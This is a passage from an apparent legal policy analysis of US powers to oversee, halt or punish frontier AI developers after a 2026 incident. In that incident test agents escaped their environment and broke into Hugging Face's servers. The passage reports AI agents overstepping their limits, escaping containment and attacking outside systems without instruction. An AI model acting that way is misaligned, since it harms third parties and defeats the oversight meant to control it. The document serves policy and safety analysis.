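Their objection is convincing for Title III and for most uses of Title I. It is weaker for section 705, which they mention and which lets the president inspect a company's "premises, or property" as well as its records. Inspectors could plausibly use this power to examine the barriers around a test environment, which failed in July. Running a model for weeks to see what it will do goes well beyond an ordinary inspection, and a court might reasonably want clearer authorization from Congress. Ball and Frazier also rely partly on Mehra's history of the Act, so their article and Mehra's paper are not fully independent readings.

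The link to defense is also closer than it was in 2023. By February 2026 the leading developers were selling, or had agreed to sell, their models to the Pentagon, and Hegseth considered Claude important enough to threaten Anthropic. The government could argue that a study of American industry's capacity to support national defense must now include frontier models, and that it can't judge their reliability without testing them.

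### Whether a power to compel production can forbid it

Politico reported a common objection to Biden's order, that the Defense Production Act "is about production... not restriction". The objection was weak against the reporting duty, because a company that files a report can go on training its model. It would be much stronger against an order to halt a training run or to shut down a model running inside its developer's company.

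The best argument for such an order relies on the allocation power. The president can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in any way and to any extent he thinks necessary for national defense. When the government rationed aluminum and copper during the Korean War, a civilian manufacturer that got none had to stop making whatever required them. Under Commerce's regulations, an allocation order can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibit it from using particular materials or facilities. An official could therefore try to order a developer to stop using a data center for a particular training run.

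But allocation is meant for shortages. The same regulations reserve it for when supply is too small to meet defense needs through priority orders. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must also find that a material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defense before controlling its distribution in the civilian market. A dangerous model isn't scarce in this sense, since the government would want fewer copies of it to exist and wouldn't be seeking any for military use.

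Advanced chips are easier to describe as scarce. The president could find that the military needs a developer's computing power and take enough of it to interrupt a training run. A court might well uphold that order if the military really needed the chips, but it could treat the need as a pretext if the president only wanted to stop the training. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason appeared "contrived". The developer might also move the model to another data center, unless the order covered all the developer's computing power.

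The government could instead allocate chips only to developers that meet safety conditions. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* considered some use of Title I to license AI hardware and models "reasonably likely". Because chips are in short supply, this approach would stay closer to the purpose of the Act. But it would also amount to a national licensing system based on a few words in a 1950 statute, which would invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine. It also wouldn't help much with a model whose developer already had the chips.

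The history of Title II, the lapsed power to take private property, gives courts another reason to hesitate. Title II was still in force when President Truman lost the steel seizure case in 1952, but his lawyers admitted that he had not met its conditions. If a president now used allocation to take control of a data center, the developer could argue that the president was reviving a power Congress had deliberately ended.

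No court has decided whether the government can use its allocation power to impose a ban. An emergency order might last long enough to be useful, since most companies would comply and sue later rather than risk criminal penalties. But a judge can sometimes suspend an order within days, and the government would have to persuade that judge that stopping a model is a way of supplying the military.

### Emergency economic powers

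The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block or regulate many transactions in a declared emergency. Its main limits are that the threat must come at least in "substantial part" from outside the United States, and that the president's power over property covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. OpenAI, an American company, ran its July tests on its own model. A lawyer could point to foreign investors in AI developers to show a foreign interest, but the danger would still have come from inside the United States.

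The law might be more useful if an escaped model copied itself onto a foreign company's servers. The president could forbid Americans to do business with that company until it shut the copy down. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June export order notes that American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so regulating a remote service under this law would have some precedent. The president would have to declare an emergency or rely on an existing one. The most obvious existing one is the emergency Trump declared in 2019 over foreign adversaries' exploitation of American information technology, but the essay says it fits poorly because it was aimed at imports.

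Legion LegalTech invoked this law's exemption for "informational materials" against the June export order. If an AI model or its answers count as informational materials, the president could not use the law to stop an American company from sending them abroad. That would matter mostly in cases of misuse, where a foreign customer wants the answers. The exemption applies less naturally when a company rents servers to a program that nobody controls.

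### Emergency communications powers

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest thing in existing law to an off switch. In a national emergency, the president can close radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, or take control of them if the government compensates the owners. Computer chips emit such radiation, so some lawyers have wondered whether the section reaches data centers. It probably doesn't, because Congress limited the devices to those "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", and servers are of little use for navigation. Congress was worried about enemy bombers following radio signals to American cities.

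A separate part of section 706 lets the president close facilities for wire communication, which might cut off a data center's connection to the outside world. That would directly address an AI agent attacking other companies over the internet, but the president can use this part only during a war or threat of war, and an escaped model might cause enormous damage without either. Ball and Frazier dismissed both this act and the emergency economic law as grounds for vetting models, because they thought courts would reject such "stretched interpretations". In a real catastrophe, a president might use section 706 anyway, and a judge might be slow to order a data center reconnected. The section is therefore a possible last resort, but it would not help officials notice an escape early.

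### The "supply chain risk" designation

The power the Pentagon used against Anthropic lets it keep a supplier out of military work. The main Pentagon statute on supply chain risk defines it as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a sensitive military system. Congress was thinking of cases such as a foreign manufacturer that hides spying equipment in a router. The dispute with Anthropic was instead about the terms on which an American company would sell its product.

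The conflicting court rulings of August and September left that dispute unsettled. Even if the Pentagon wins in every court, the power would do little about loss of control. It can stop the military from buying a model, which may protect military systems if the model is unreliable. It does not require the developer to report an escape, let inspectors in, or stop running the model for itself and its other customers. It would not have affected OpenAI's prototype, which had no customers.

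While the February threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic was still pending, Rozenshtein found it hard to reconcile with Hegseth's description of the company as a "supply chain risk". An order under the Act would have treated Claude as so important to national defense that the government could compel Anthropic to supply it, while the label treated the company as a danger to the military. If a future administration tried to use either power against a model it honestly considered unsafe, it would have to persuade judges who remember that dispute.

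## Whether criminal law and liability for harm reach an AI system that acts on its own

President Trump claimed "CRIMINAL" as well as regulatory power over AI companies. The obvious law to test that claim against is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, says, "If a human had done the same thing, it would be a felony." That is almost certainly true of a human who meant to do it. But the Act mostly punishes people for what they intended, so the break-in doesn't by itself show that anyone at OpenAI committed a crime.

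### The hacking statute, element by element

The Act, section 1030 of title 18 of the US Code, covers practically every computer connected to the internet. Four of its offenses most closely match the July breach.

| Offense | What the person must do | State of mind about damage | Usual maximum for a first offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization, or beyond it, and obtain information | None required | 1 year in prison, or 5 if, for example, the information is worth over $5,000 |
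| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program, code or command | Intent to cause damage | 10 years |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization | Recklessness | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization | None required, but both damage and loss must result | 1 year |

The longer terms for (A) and (B) apply when the harm is serious, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

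The agents' conduct meets most of the elements that don't concern state of mind. They entered Hugging Face's servers without permission and copied private code, which counts as obtaining information. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system, and running foreign code on production servers probably qualifies. Loss includes what the victim spends on investigation and repair. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) concluded that a human who knowingly broke into another organization's systems this way would be committing a crime, but that the question is harder when an autonomous agent does it.

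Intent would be difficult to prove, because no evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka noted that breaching a real company was never the assigned task. Offense (A) requires a person to intend damage, even though it doesn't require access. Offenses (B) and (C) don't require intent to cause damage, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that a person intended the unauthorized access. In 1986 Congress adopted that standard for the offense of obtaining information, replacing "knowingly" with "intentionally" partly to protect people who stumble into someone else's files.

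Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, are more optimistic about a prosecution. They argue that OpenAI may have recklessly disregarded a known risk by telling highly capable models to exploit software flaws, with safeguards off and a restricted connection to the outside world. Their account of recklessness is persuasive, but offense (B) also requires intentional access, which recklessness about damage can't replace. The two court cases they rely on have the same weakness.

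In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread through university and military computers and crashed many of them. He hadn't meant to crash them, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the unauthorized access. The decision would help a prosecutor charge a developer over unintended damage, but it wouldn't help prove intentional access, because Morris designed his program to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI designed its test to keep the agents in. The second case was a 2021 civil suit over a Porsche software update that unintentionally damaged customers' cars. A judge in Georgia let the suit go ahead, but Porsche, like Morris, had meant its software to reach the machines it damaged.

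A prosecutor could also treat the agents as tools. Under another federal statute, a person who "willfully causes" someone or something else to carry out a crime is as guilty as if he had done it himself. This theory would work well against a criminal who orders an AI agent to rob a bank's customers. It fails when nobody willed the act, so it covers misuse much better than loss of control.

### Guilt through employees, and known risks

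Federal courts hold a corporation responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. The Supreme Court approved this approach in 1909, in a case about illegal railroad rebates. But Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a corporation's guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". An AI agent is not an employee, and the law does not recognize it as having intent that a court could attribute to its owner.

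Sometimes no single employee knows enough to be guilty. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury combine what several bank employees knew to decide what the bank knew. Prosecutors could try to do the same with what one OpenAI team saw in May and the alert that other staff received on June 27. That might prove the company knew its agents were reaching the internet, but it can't prove an intent to break into Hugging Face, because none of the employees had one.

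The evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk is fairly strong. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points to a May 11 paper on the ExploitGym test, co-written by OpenAI researchers. GPT-5.5 captured 210 "flags", the markers of a successful attack, but 90 didn't count because the model had used a flaw other than the one assigned. Researchers at OpenAI therefore knew two months before the breach that models taking this test didn't always follow their instructions. Using the wrong flaw in a practice target is much less alarming than leaving the test environment, so the May sightings of agents on the internet are better evidence of what the company knew.

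Recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A jury might see the choice to continue the evaluation after the June 27 alert as an honest misjudgment or as reckless toward other people's computers. Under offense (B), that question would decide the case only if prosecutors had already proved intentional access. They would have a much stronger case if employees learned that agents were inside an outsider's servers and chose to let them continue.

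Congress has made negligence a crime in some other dangerous activities. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, negligently causing certain spills is a misdemeanor. In 1999 a federal appeals court upheld a construction supervisor's conviction after a worker's backhoe broke an oil pipeline in Alaska, even though nobody intended the spill and the supervisor was at home when it happened. Discussing British law, Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing an AI system that can cause serious cyber harm should be a crime. An American version would need a new statute, because prosecutors can't ignore the intent requirement that Congress wrote into the hacking law.

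Existing criminal law is more useful against a cover-up. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission investigation and concealing a felony after hackers stole data on millions of people. An executive at an AI company who lied to investigators about an escape, or destroyed the records, could face similar charges. However, the obstruction charge depended on an investigation already under way, and the law against concealing a felony applies only if someone has committed one.

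### Investigations, but no reported charges

Cohen and colleagues report that Trump's June 2 executive order told the attorney general to prioritize hacking cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The order could bring more prosecutors to such cases, but it doesn't change what they must prove. Its wording also describes a person using AI as a tool.

No criminal charge over the July breach had been reported by early December 2026. The official inquiries whose legal basis is public are civil. Alabama's subpoena asked whether OpenAI's controls and oversight had violated state consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier, also served a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware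 DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Senator Josh Hawley, who can demand answers but can't bring charges, began his own inquiry in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) avoids the problem of intent. Section 5 of its founding statute forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the agency ordinarily doesn't have to prove that a company meant any harm. A practice is unfair if it meets all three parts of a test:

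1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The word "likely" lets the FTC act before anyone is hurt. The second part is easy to meet when an agent escapes, because people can't protect themselves from a model they have never heard of. The victims don't have to be the company's customers. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld an unfairness ruling against the operators of a website that let fraudsters print checks on strangers' bank accounts.

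The other parts are harder to prove for the July breach. The breach mainly injured a company, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the public files that its users download. OpenAI could also argue that the public benefits when developers find out what their models can do. The FTC could answer that a better-sealed test might have produced the same benefit. That argument is plausible for this breach but would be a weak one for halting all such tests.

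The FTC has used its unfairness power against poor computer security for years, and a federal appeals court approved that use in a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham. Three years later, another court threw out an order that told LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain a "reasonable" security program, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order telling a developer to keep its models under reasonable control would probably have the same problem. The FTC would need to set specific requirements, and there are no agreed standards for containing a frontier model on which to base them.

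#### Whether a broken safety promise is deception

A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that affects their choices. A developer that falsely advertises that it tests every model in a sealed environment would mislead a business that bought the service for that reason. A general promise to develop AI "responsibly" would be much harder to enforce, because a court couldn't easily determine whether the developer had broken it.

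States have similar laws. In a complaint filed in June, the Florida Attorney General blamed OpenAI's "misrepresentations about ChatGPT" for harm to its users, including suicides. That case concerns what the company told people about a public product. A promise about internal tests, by contrast, may not influence anyone who buys a chatbot subscription. Another drawback of deception law is that it makes a developer that publishes detailed safety commitments easier to sue than one that promises nothing.

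#### Penalties and demands for information

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It can order the company to stop and then seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company disobeys. Facebook, for example, paid no fine when it settled privacy charges in 2012, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that settlement. The FTC can seek penalties for a first offense if the company broke a specific rule or did something it already knew the FTC had formally condemned. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of recovering consumers' money directly in federal court.

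The FTC is already investigating AI developers. A spokesperson confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas went out on October 14, and each was more than 50 pages long, a person familiar with the investigation told Axios. They cover security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, and the FTC plans to make top executives testify, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Axios story, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

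This could reveal much more than the company-approved reviews of the July breach. In *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024) point out that an agency can see records that companies keep secret and can investigate a general risk before anyone is injured. They also warn that the FTC may struggle to hire enough technologists to understand the records it obtains.

Another part of the FTC's statute, section 6(b), lets the agency order companies to file special reports about their business even when it doesn't suspect a violation. The FTC used this power to study investments in AI developers in 2024 and companion chatbots in 2025. It could plausibly order frontier developers to report every escape from a test environment. A demand to ten or more companies would normally need approval from the White House budget office, but there are few enough frontier developers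 that the FTC could stay below that number. Along with the Defense Production Act, section 6(b) is one of the better existing ways for the government to learn of a danger. Its main weaknesses are that the FTC has to choose to use it and that it doesn't authorize the agency to order a shutdown.

### Negligence by a developer

A victim who sues for negligence must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused a loss of a kind the law compensates, but need not prove that anyone intended the harm. According to legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, such suits would probably depend on whether the harm was foreseeable, which will become easier to argue as incidents accumulate. In late July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests, because a "misconfiguration" had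 left the test environments connected to the internet. Any developer that makes the same mistake now will find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or whether their conduct contributed to it.

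The new law is already part of a case over the July breach. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without authorization, and does not seek damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Hugging Face is not a party. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

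LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which covers a defendant who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint). That wording is easier to satisfy than the federal requirement of intentional access. But a law that removes a defense doesn't prove the plaintiff's case, so LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly. It alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were "running amok", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The May and June warnings support part of that claim, but they don't establish that staff knew about the Hugging Face intrusion while it was happening.

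Legal scholars have proposed several ways to deal with AI systems that cause harm but have no intentions a court can examine. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that the law should judge AI systems by objective standards of behavior and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt compares AI agents with human employees and other representatives, and warns that the usual methods of incentives, monitoring and punishment may work badly on systems that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build agents that refuse to break important laws, and that the law place duties directly on the agents without giving them the rights of a person. A court could then find that an agent had acted illegally, but a victim would still need to recover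 money from a company.

#### Losses that the law may not compensate

Hugging Face could try to recover its costs under the federal hacking statute, which allows civil suits as well as prosecutions. It would face the same problem of intentional access. The statute also bars civil claims for "negligent design or manufacture" of software. OpenAI could cite that bar if Hugging Face argued that OpenAI had built its models or their test environment badly.

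Ordinary negligence law is also limited because many courts refuse to compensate purely financial losses, meaning those that don't come from an injury or from damage to the plaintiff's property. California's Supreme Court applied that rule in 2019 to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighborhood. If an escaped AI system shut down a payment network for a week, shops all over the country could lose sales and recover nothing from the AI system's developer.

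Product liability doesn't depend on carelessness, but courts long hesitated to treat software as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app after her son's suicide. That reasoning would help someone injured by a publicly released model, but probably not someone injured by an unreleased prototype.

The rule for abnormally dangerous activities might fill that gap. People who blast with explosives, for example, must pay for the physical harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed treating the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems this way. The rule could cover internal use because it doesn't depend on a sale. But judges have traditionally reserved it for activities that remain very dangerous however careful people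 are, and a developer would argue that it doesn't apply because better containment could have prevented the July breach.

### A firm can lose only what it owns

No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a training run has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $100 billion. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, it would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of the damage, so its expected liability is at most $10 billion.

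Now suppose that a safety measure costing $30 billion would remove the risk. Society would gain a net $70 billion, but the developer would spend $30 billion to avoid an expected liability of $10 billion. If money were its only concern, it would skip the measure. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court's judgment has no effect beyond what the defendant can pay. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also leave no plaintiffs or courts.

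The calculation leaves out some reasons for caution. Executives don't want to die in a disaster or destroy their company, and they may care about other people. But they may also think the risk is much smaller than 1 percent, or expect a rival to take it anyway.

Compulsory insurance could help with moderate disasters, since an insurer would want to inspect a developer's safeguards before setting a price, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion. Weil suggests making developers pay extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 50 percent chance of causing a $10 million accident, and that the two disasters never happen together. To make up the missing $90 billion of expected liability, a court would have to add $180 billion in damages for the smaller accident. That is 18,000 times the actual loss, and the Supreme Court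 said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Congress could impose such damages more easily than a judge could, because courts give legislatures more freedom to set penalties by statute.

### Lawsuits that ask a court to halt development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs warn that the companies' pursuit of AI as broadly capable as people could lead to a permanent loss of control. They also quote the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei, who estimated a one in four chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

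The suit uses California's Unfair Competition Law, as LASST's does. That law lets private plaintiffs seek an order against unlawful or unfair business practices but does not offer them damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- trying to build AI that matches people's general abilities or far exceeds them
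- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into outsiders' computers
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain.

The fourth has the clearest connection to an existing prohibition, because California already bans hacking. No statute bars a company from trying to build superintelligence. For the broader claims, the plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's health, safety or property. California courts have applied it to companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes, so it can cover a widespread hazard from a commercial product. But lead had already poisoned children by the time of those rulings, while most of the harm in this case is predicted.

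The plaintiffs must also show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this requirement may be easier to meet than it looks. The remedy they seek is probably a bigger obstacle. California judges can decline an unfair competition claim that would require them to make complex economic policy, and ordering a freeze on five of the world's leading AI developers would require that. As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

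State officials are asking for narrower orders. In September Florida asked the judge in its case against OpenAI to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters story. After Florida filed the motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight other states sued the company in October, asking a court to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. A judge who granted that request would have to decide what counts as proof of alignment, and researchers disagree about that.

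Courts can therefore help stop a danger before the worst harm happens, and a judge can issue a temporary order within days. But someone has to know about the danger and persuade the judge that it is real. Two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, and Hugging Face did not know whom to blame until OpenAI came forward. A lawsuit can then force a company to hand over internal records, but getting them may take months and the court may keep the records secret.

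Fear of liability can also change what developers write down. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to weaken a safeguard, the risks they considered and who approved it, because this record may help them rebut a charge of recklessness. It would also help an investigator. But a record that shows staff ignored a serious warning becomes evidence against the company, so some companies may prefer not to look closely for problems.

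These laws are least useful for outside testing. The best existing route is probably an FTC settlement. After data breaches, the agency has often required companies to let independent experts assess their security for 20 years. It could negotiate similar terms with an AI developer, including tests of the barriers that contain its models. Such an agreement would normally follow a suspected violation and bind only the company that signed it.

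## Whether voluntary agreements and state laws fill the gap

Government testers already examine some frontier models before release, with the developers' consent. In 2024 the body now called CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. In May 2026 it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceX's AI business), and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, which testers need in order to see what a model can do.

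A developer that ended its agreement would break no law. CAISI could not fine the company, demand the model or delay its release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements also left out some frontier developers and did not provide for telling the public about the tests. Their wording concerns models headed for release, so they probably gave CAISI no right to see the OpenAI prototype that did most of the damage in July. When the Commerce Department gave CAISI its present name in 2025, it told the center to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which are mainly misuse risks.

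### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), tried to make the government's early access to models more regular. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask the government whether a model still in development was a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could let officials use it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" got it, and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

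The order made cyberattack ability the only test of whether a model is covered. The agencies were to develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency was to set the threshold. A model that hacked poorly but often deceived its overseers would not be covered. A model does need some hacking skill to break out of a test environment, so officials who measure that skill learn something about which models could escape, but much less about which would try. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, and a test in which officials tell a model to attack a practice target can't measure how often models will attack without being told to.

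The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a wider shift from AI safety, which includes giving models human values, to protecting AI and other systems from attack. A presidential memorandum issued three days later came closer to addressing loss of control, because it directed national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". But this instruction to government buyers puts no duty on a developer testing a model on its own servers.

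The order does not penalize a developer for refusing. The framework section also states that it does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That sentence limits only what the section itself authorizes, so it is narrower than it may have sounded to developers. Another clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, so the Commerce Department did not violate the order when it used export controls against Anthropic ten days later.

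Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House in early August to settle the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president on September 9 to publish the framework. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the government has asked for anything beyond cyber testing, or what it has told companies about the consequences of refusing.

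### Whether the testing is really voluntary

Ball and Frazier had argued in May that the government could get most of what it wanted from early testing without a new law. Their plan uses powers that two agencies already have, and works like this:

1. A developer gives CAISI a model with new capabilities two or three weeks before general release.
2. CAISI runs objective tests, which it has made public, to see whether the model would expose hospitals, election offices or other bodies to attack.
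3. If it would, CAISI alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks.
4. CISA's director considers whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", the condition that the Homeland Security Act sets for using extra powers.
5. If that condition is met, CISA can draw on an existing fund to help likely victims find weaknesses and watch for intruders.

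They expected developers to agree out of self-interest. A company that skipped the tests would face terrible publicity if criminals then used its model. They imagined a developer releasing a strong hacking model days before an election and then having to answer claims that it had helped someone tamper with the vote count. Companies would also prefer a short, predictable wait to compulsory review. CISA would have to protect the information it received, or companies would stop sharing it.

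The plan has a sound legal basis up to the fourth step, since CAISI needs no special authority to test a model it is given. After that, the word "specific" may be an obstacle, because a powerful new model raises the general risk of attacks, but officials might not be able to name the particular incident they expect. The plan also begins shortly before a public release, which is too late for an escape during internal testing. Its help for likely victims would still be useful against an escaped agent.

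The first prominent test of developers' willingness to cooperate came on June 26, when OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI limited access to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI agreed, as Ball and Frazier predicted, but only two weeks earlier a letter from the Commerce Department had led Anthropic to take two models offline, so it is unclear whether OpenAI acted out of self-interest, public spirit or fear.

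The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* attributes companies' cooperation to fear. In it, Adam Conner concedes that no single step the administration took amounts to licensing. But officials now decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it, and they showed with Anthropic what they can do to a company that displeases them. Conner argues that together these amount to a licensing system without a statute. David Sacks, from the opposite political side, had warned Trump in May that voluntary vetting would become such a system.

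The argument is persuasive largely because the rules are unpublished. Conner writes that an administration with secret rules could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's. He offers no evidence that either has happened. Even so, developers may have less protection under the present arrangement than under a licensing law, which would normally give them published criteria and a way to appeal.

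"Licensing" overstates what the government can lawfully do. A drug company that sells an unapproved medicine commits an offense, whereas OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 without breaking any publicly known rule. To stop it, the Commerce Department would have had to send another "is informed" letter, with the same legal weaknesses as the one it sent Anthropic. The difference is smaller in practice, because few companies would want to risk receiving one. The law firm HSF Kramer advised clients that the threat of sudden export controls "places significant risk around nonparticipation". It also noted that Anthropic got the letter even though it had shown officials its model before release and cooperated with them on the risks. A developer might conclude that early access gives the government more reasons to intervene without protecting the company.

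The staged release governed customer access, so it did little to address loss of control. On July 8, the day the main attack on Hugging Face began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. Nothing published suggests that anyone had told officials about the warning signs at OpenAI in May and June.

Conner writes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose the restriction, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it.

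### The White House Accord

The federal arrangement that deals most directly with loss of control is also the one with the least law behind it. On September 29, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, are not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies training frontier models should set up:

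- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether problems get fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes a separate assessment
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The July breach closely fits that description, and because the controls apply during training, they could cover a prototype that the company never means to sell. CAISI's agreements and the June order cover such breaches and prototypes less clearly.

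The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the White House's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The task force had adopted its charter only in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet to review compliance by the same January date, according to a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

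These dates are useful because outsiders can check some of them, such as the New Year's Day deadline for naming an auditor. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one in December and have no findings a year later. The standards due in January are also internal, so two companies could meet the deadline with very different rules about when to stop a test.

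Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. A company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment and might anger the president. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to sue a company for deception if it falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls, but a company that openly refused to hire an auditor would not be deceiving anyone. The administration could also retaliate through contracts or export controls, which raises the same concerns about arbitrary power as the threat behind the June order.

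The Accord's largest gap is that its published commitments do not require anyone to report anything to a federal official. The internal team and the auditor report to the company's own board. Following the four layers last May would have been an improvement for OpenAI, because its directors might have learned that agents were reaching the internet without permission.

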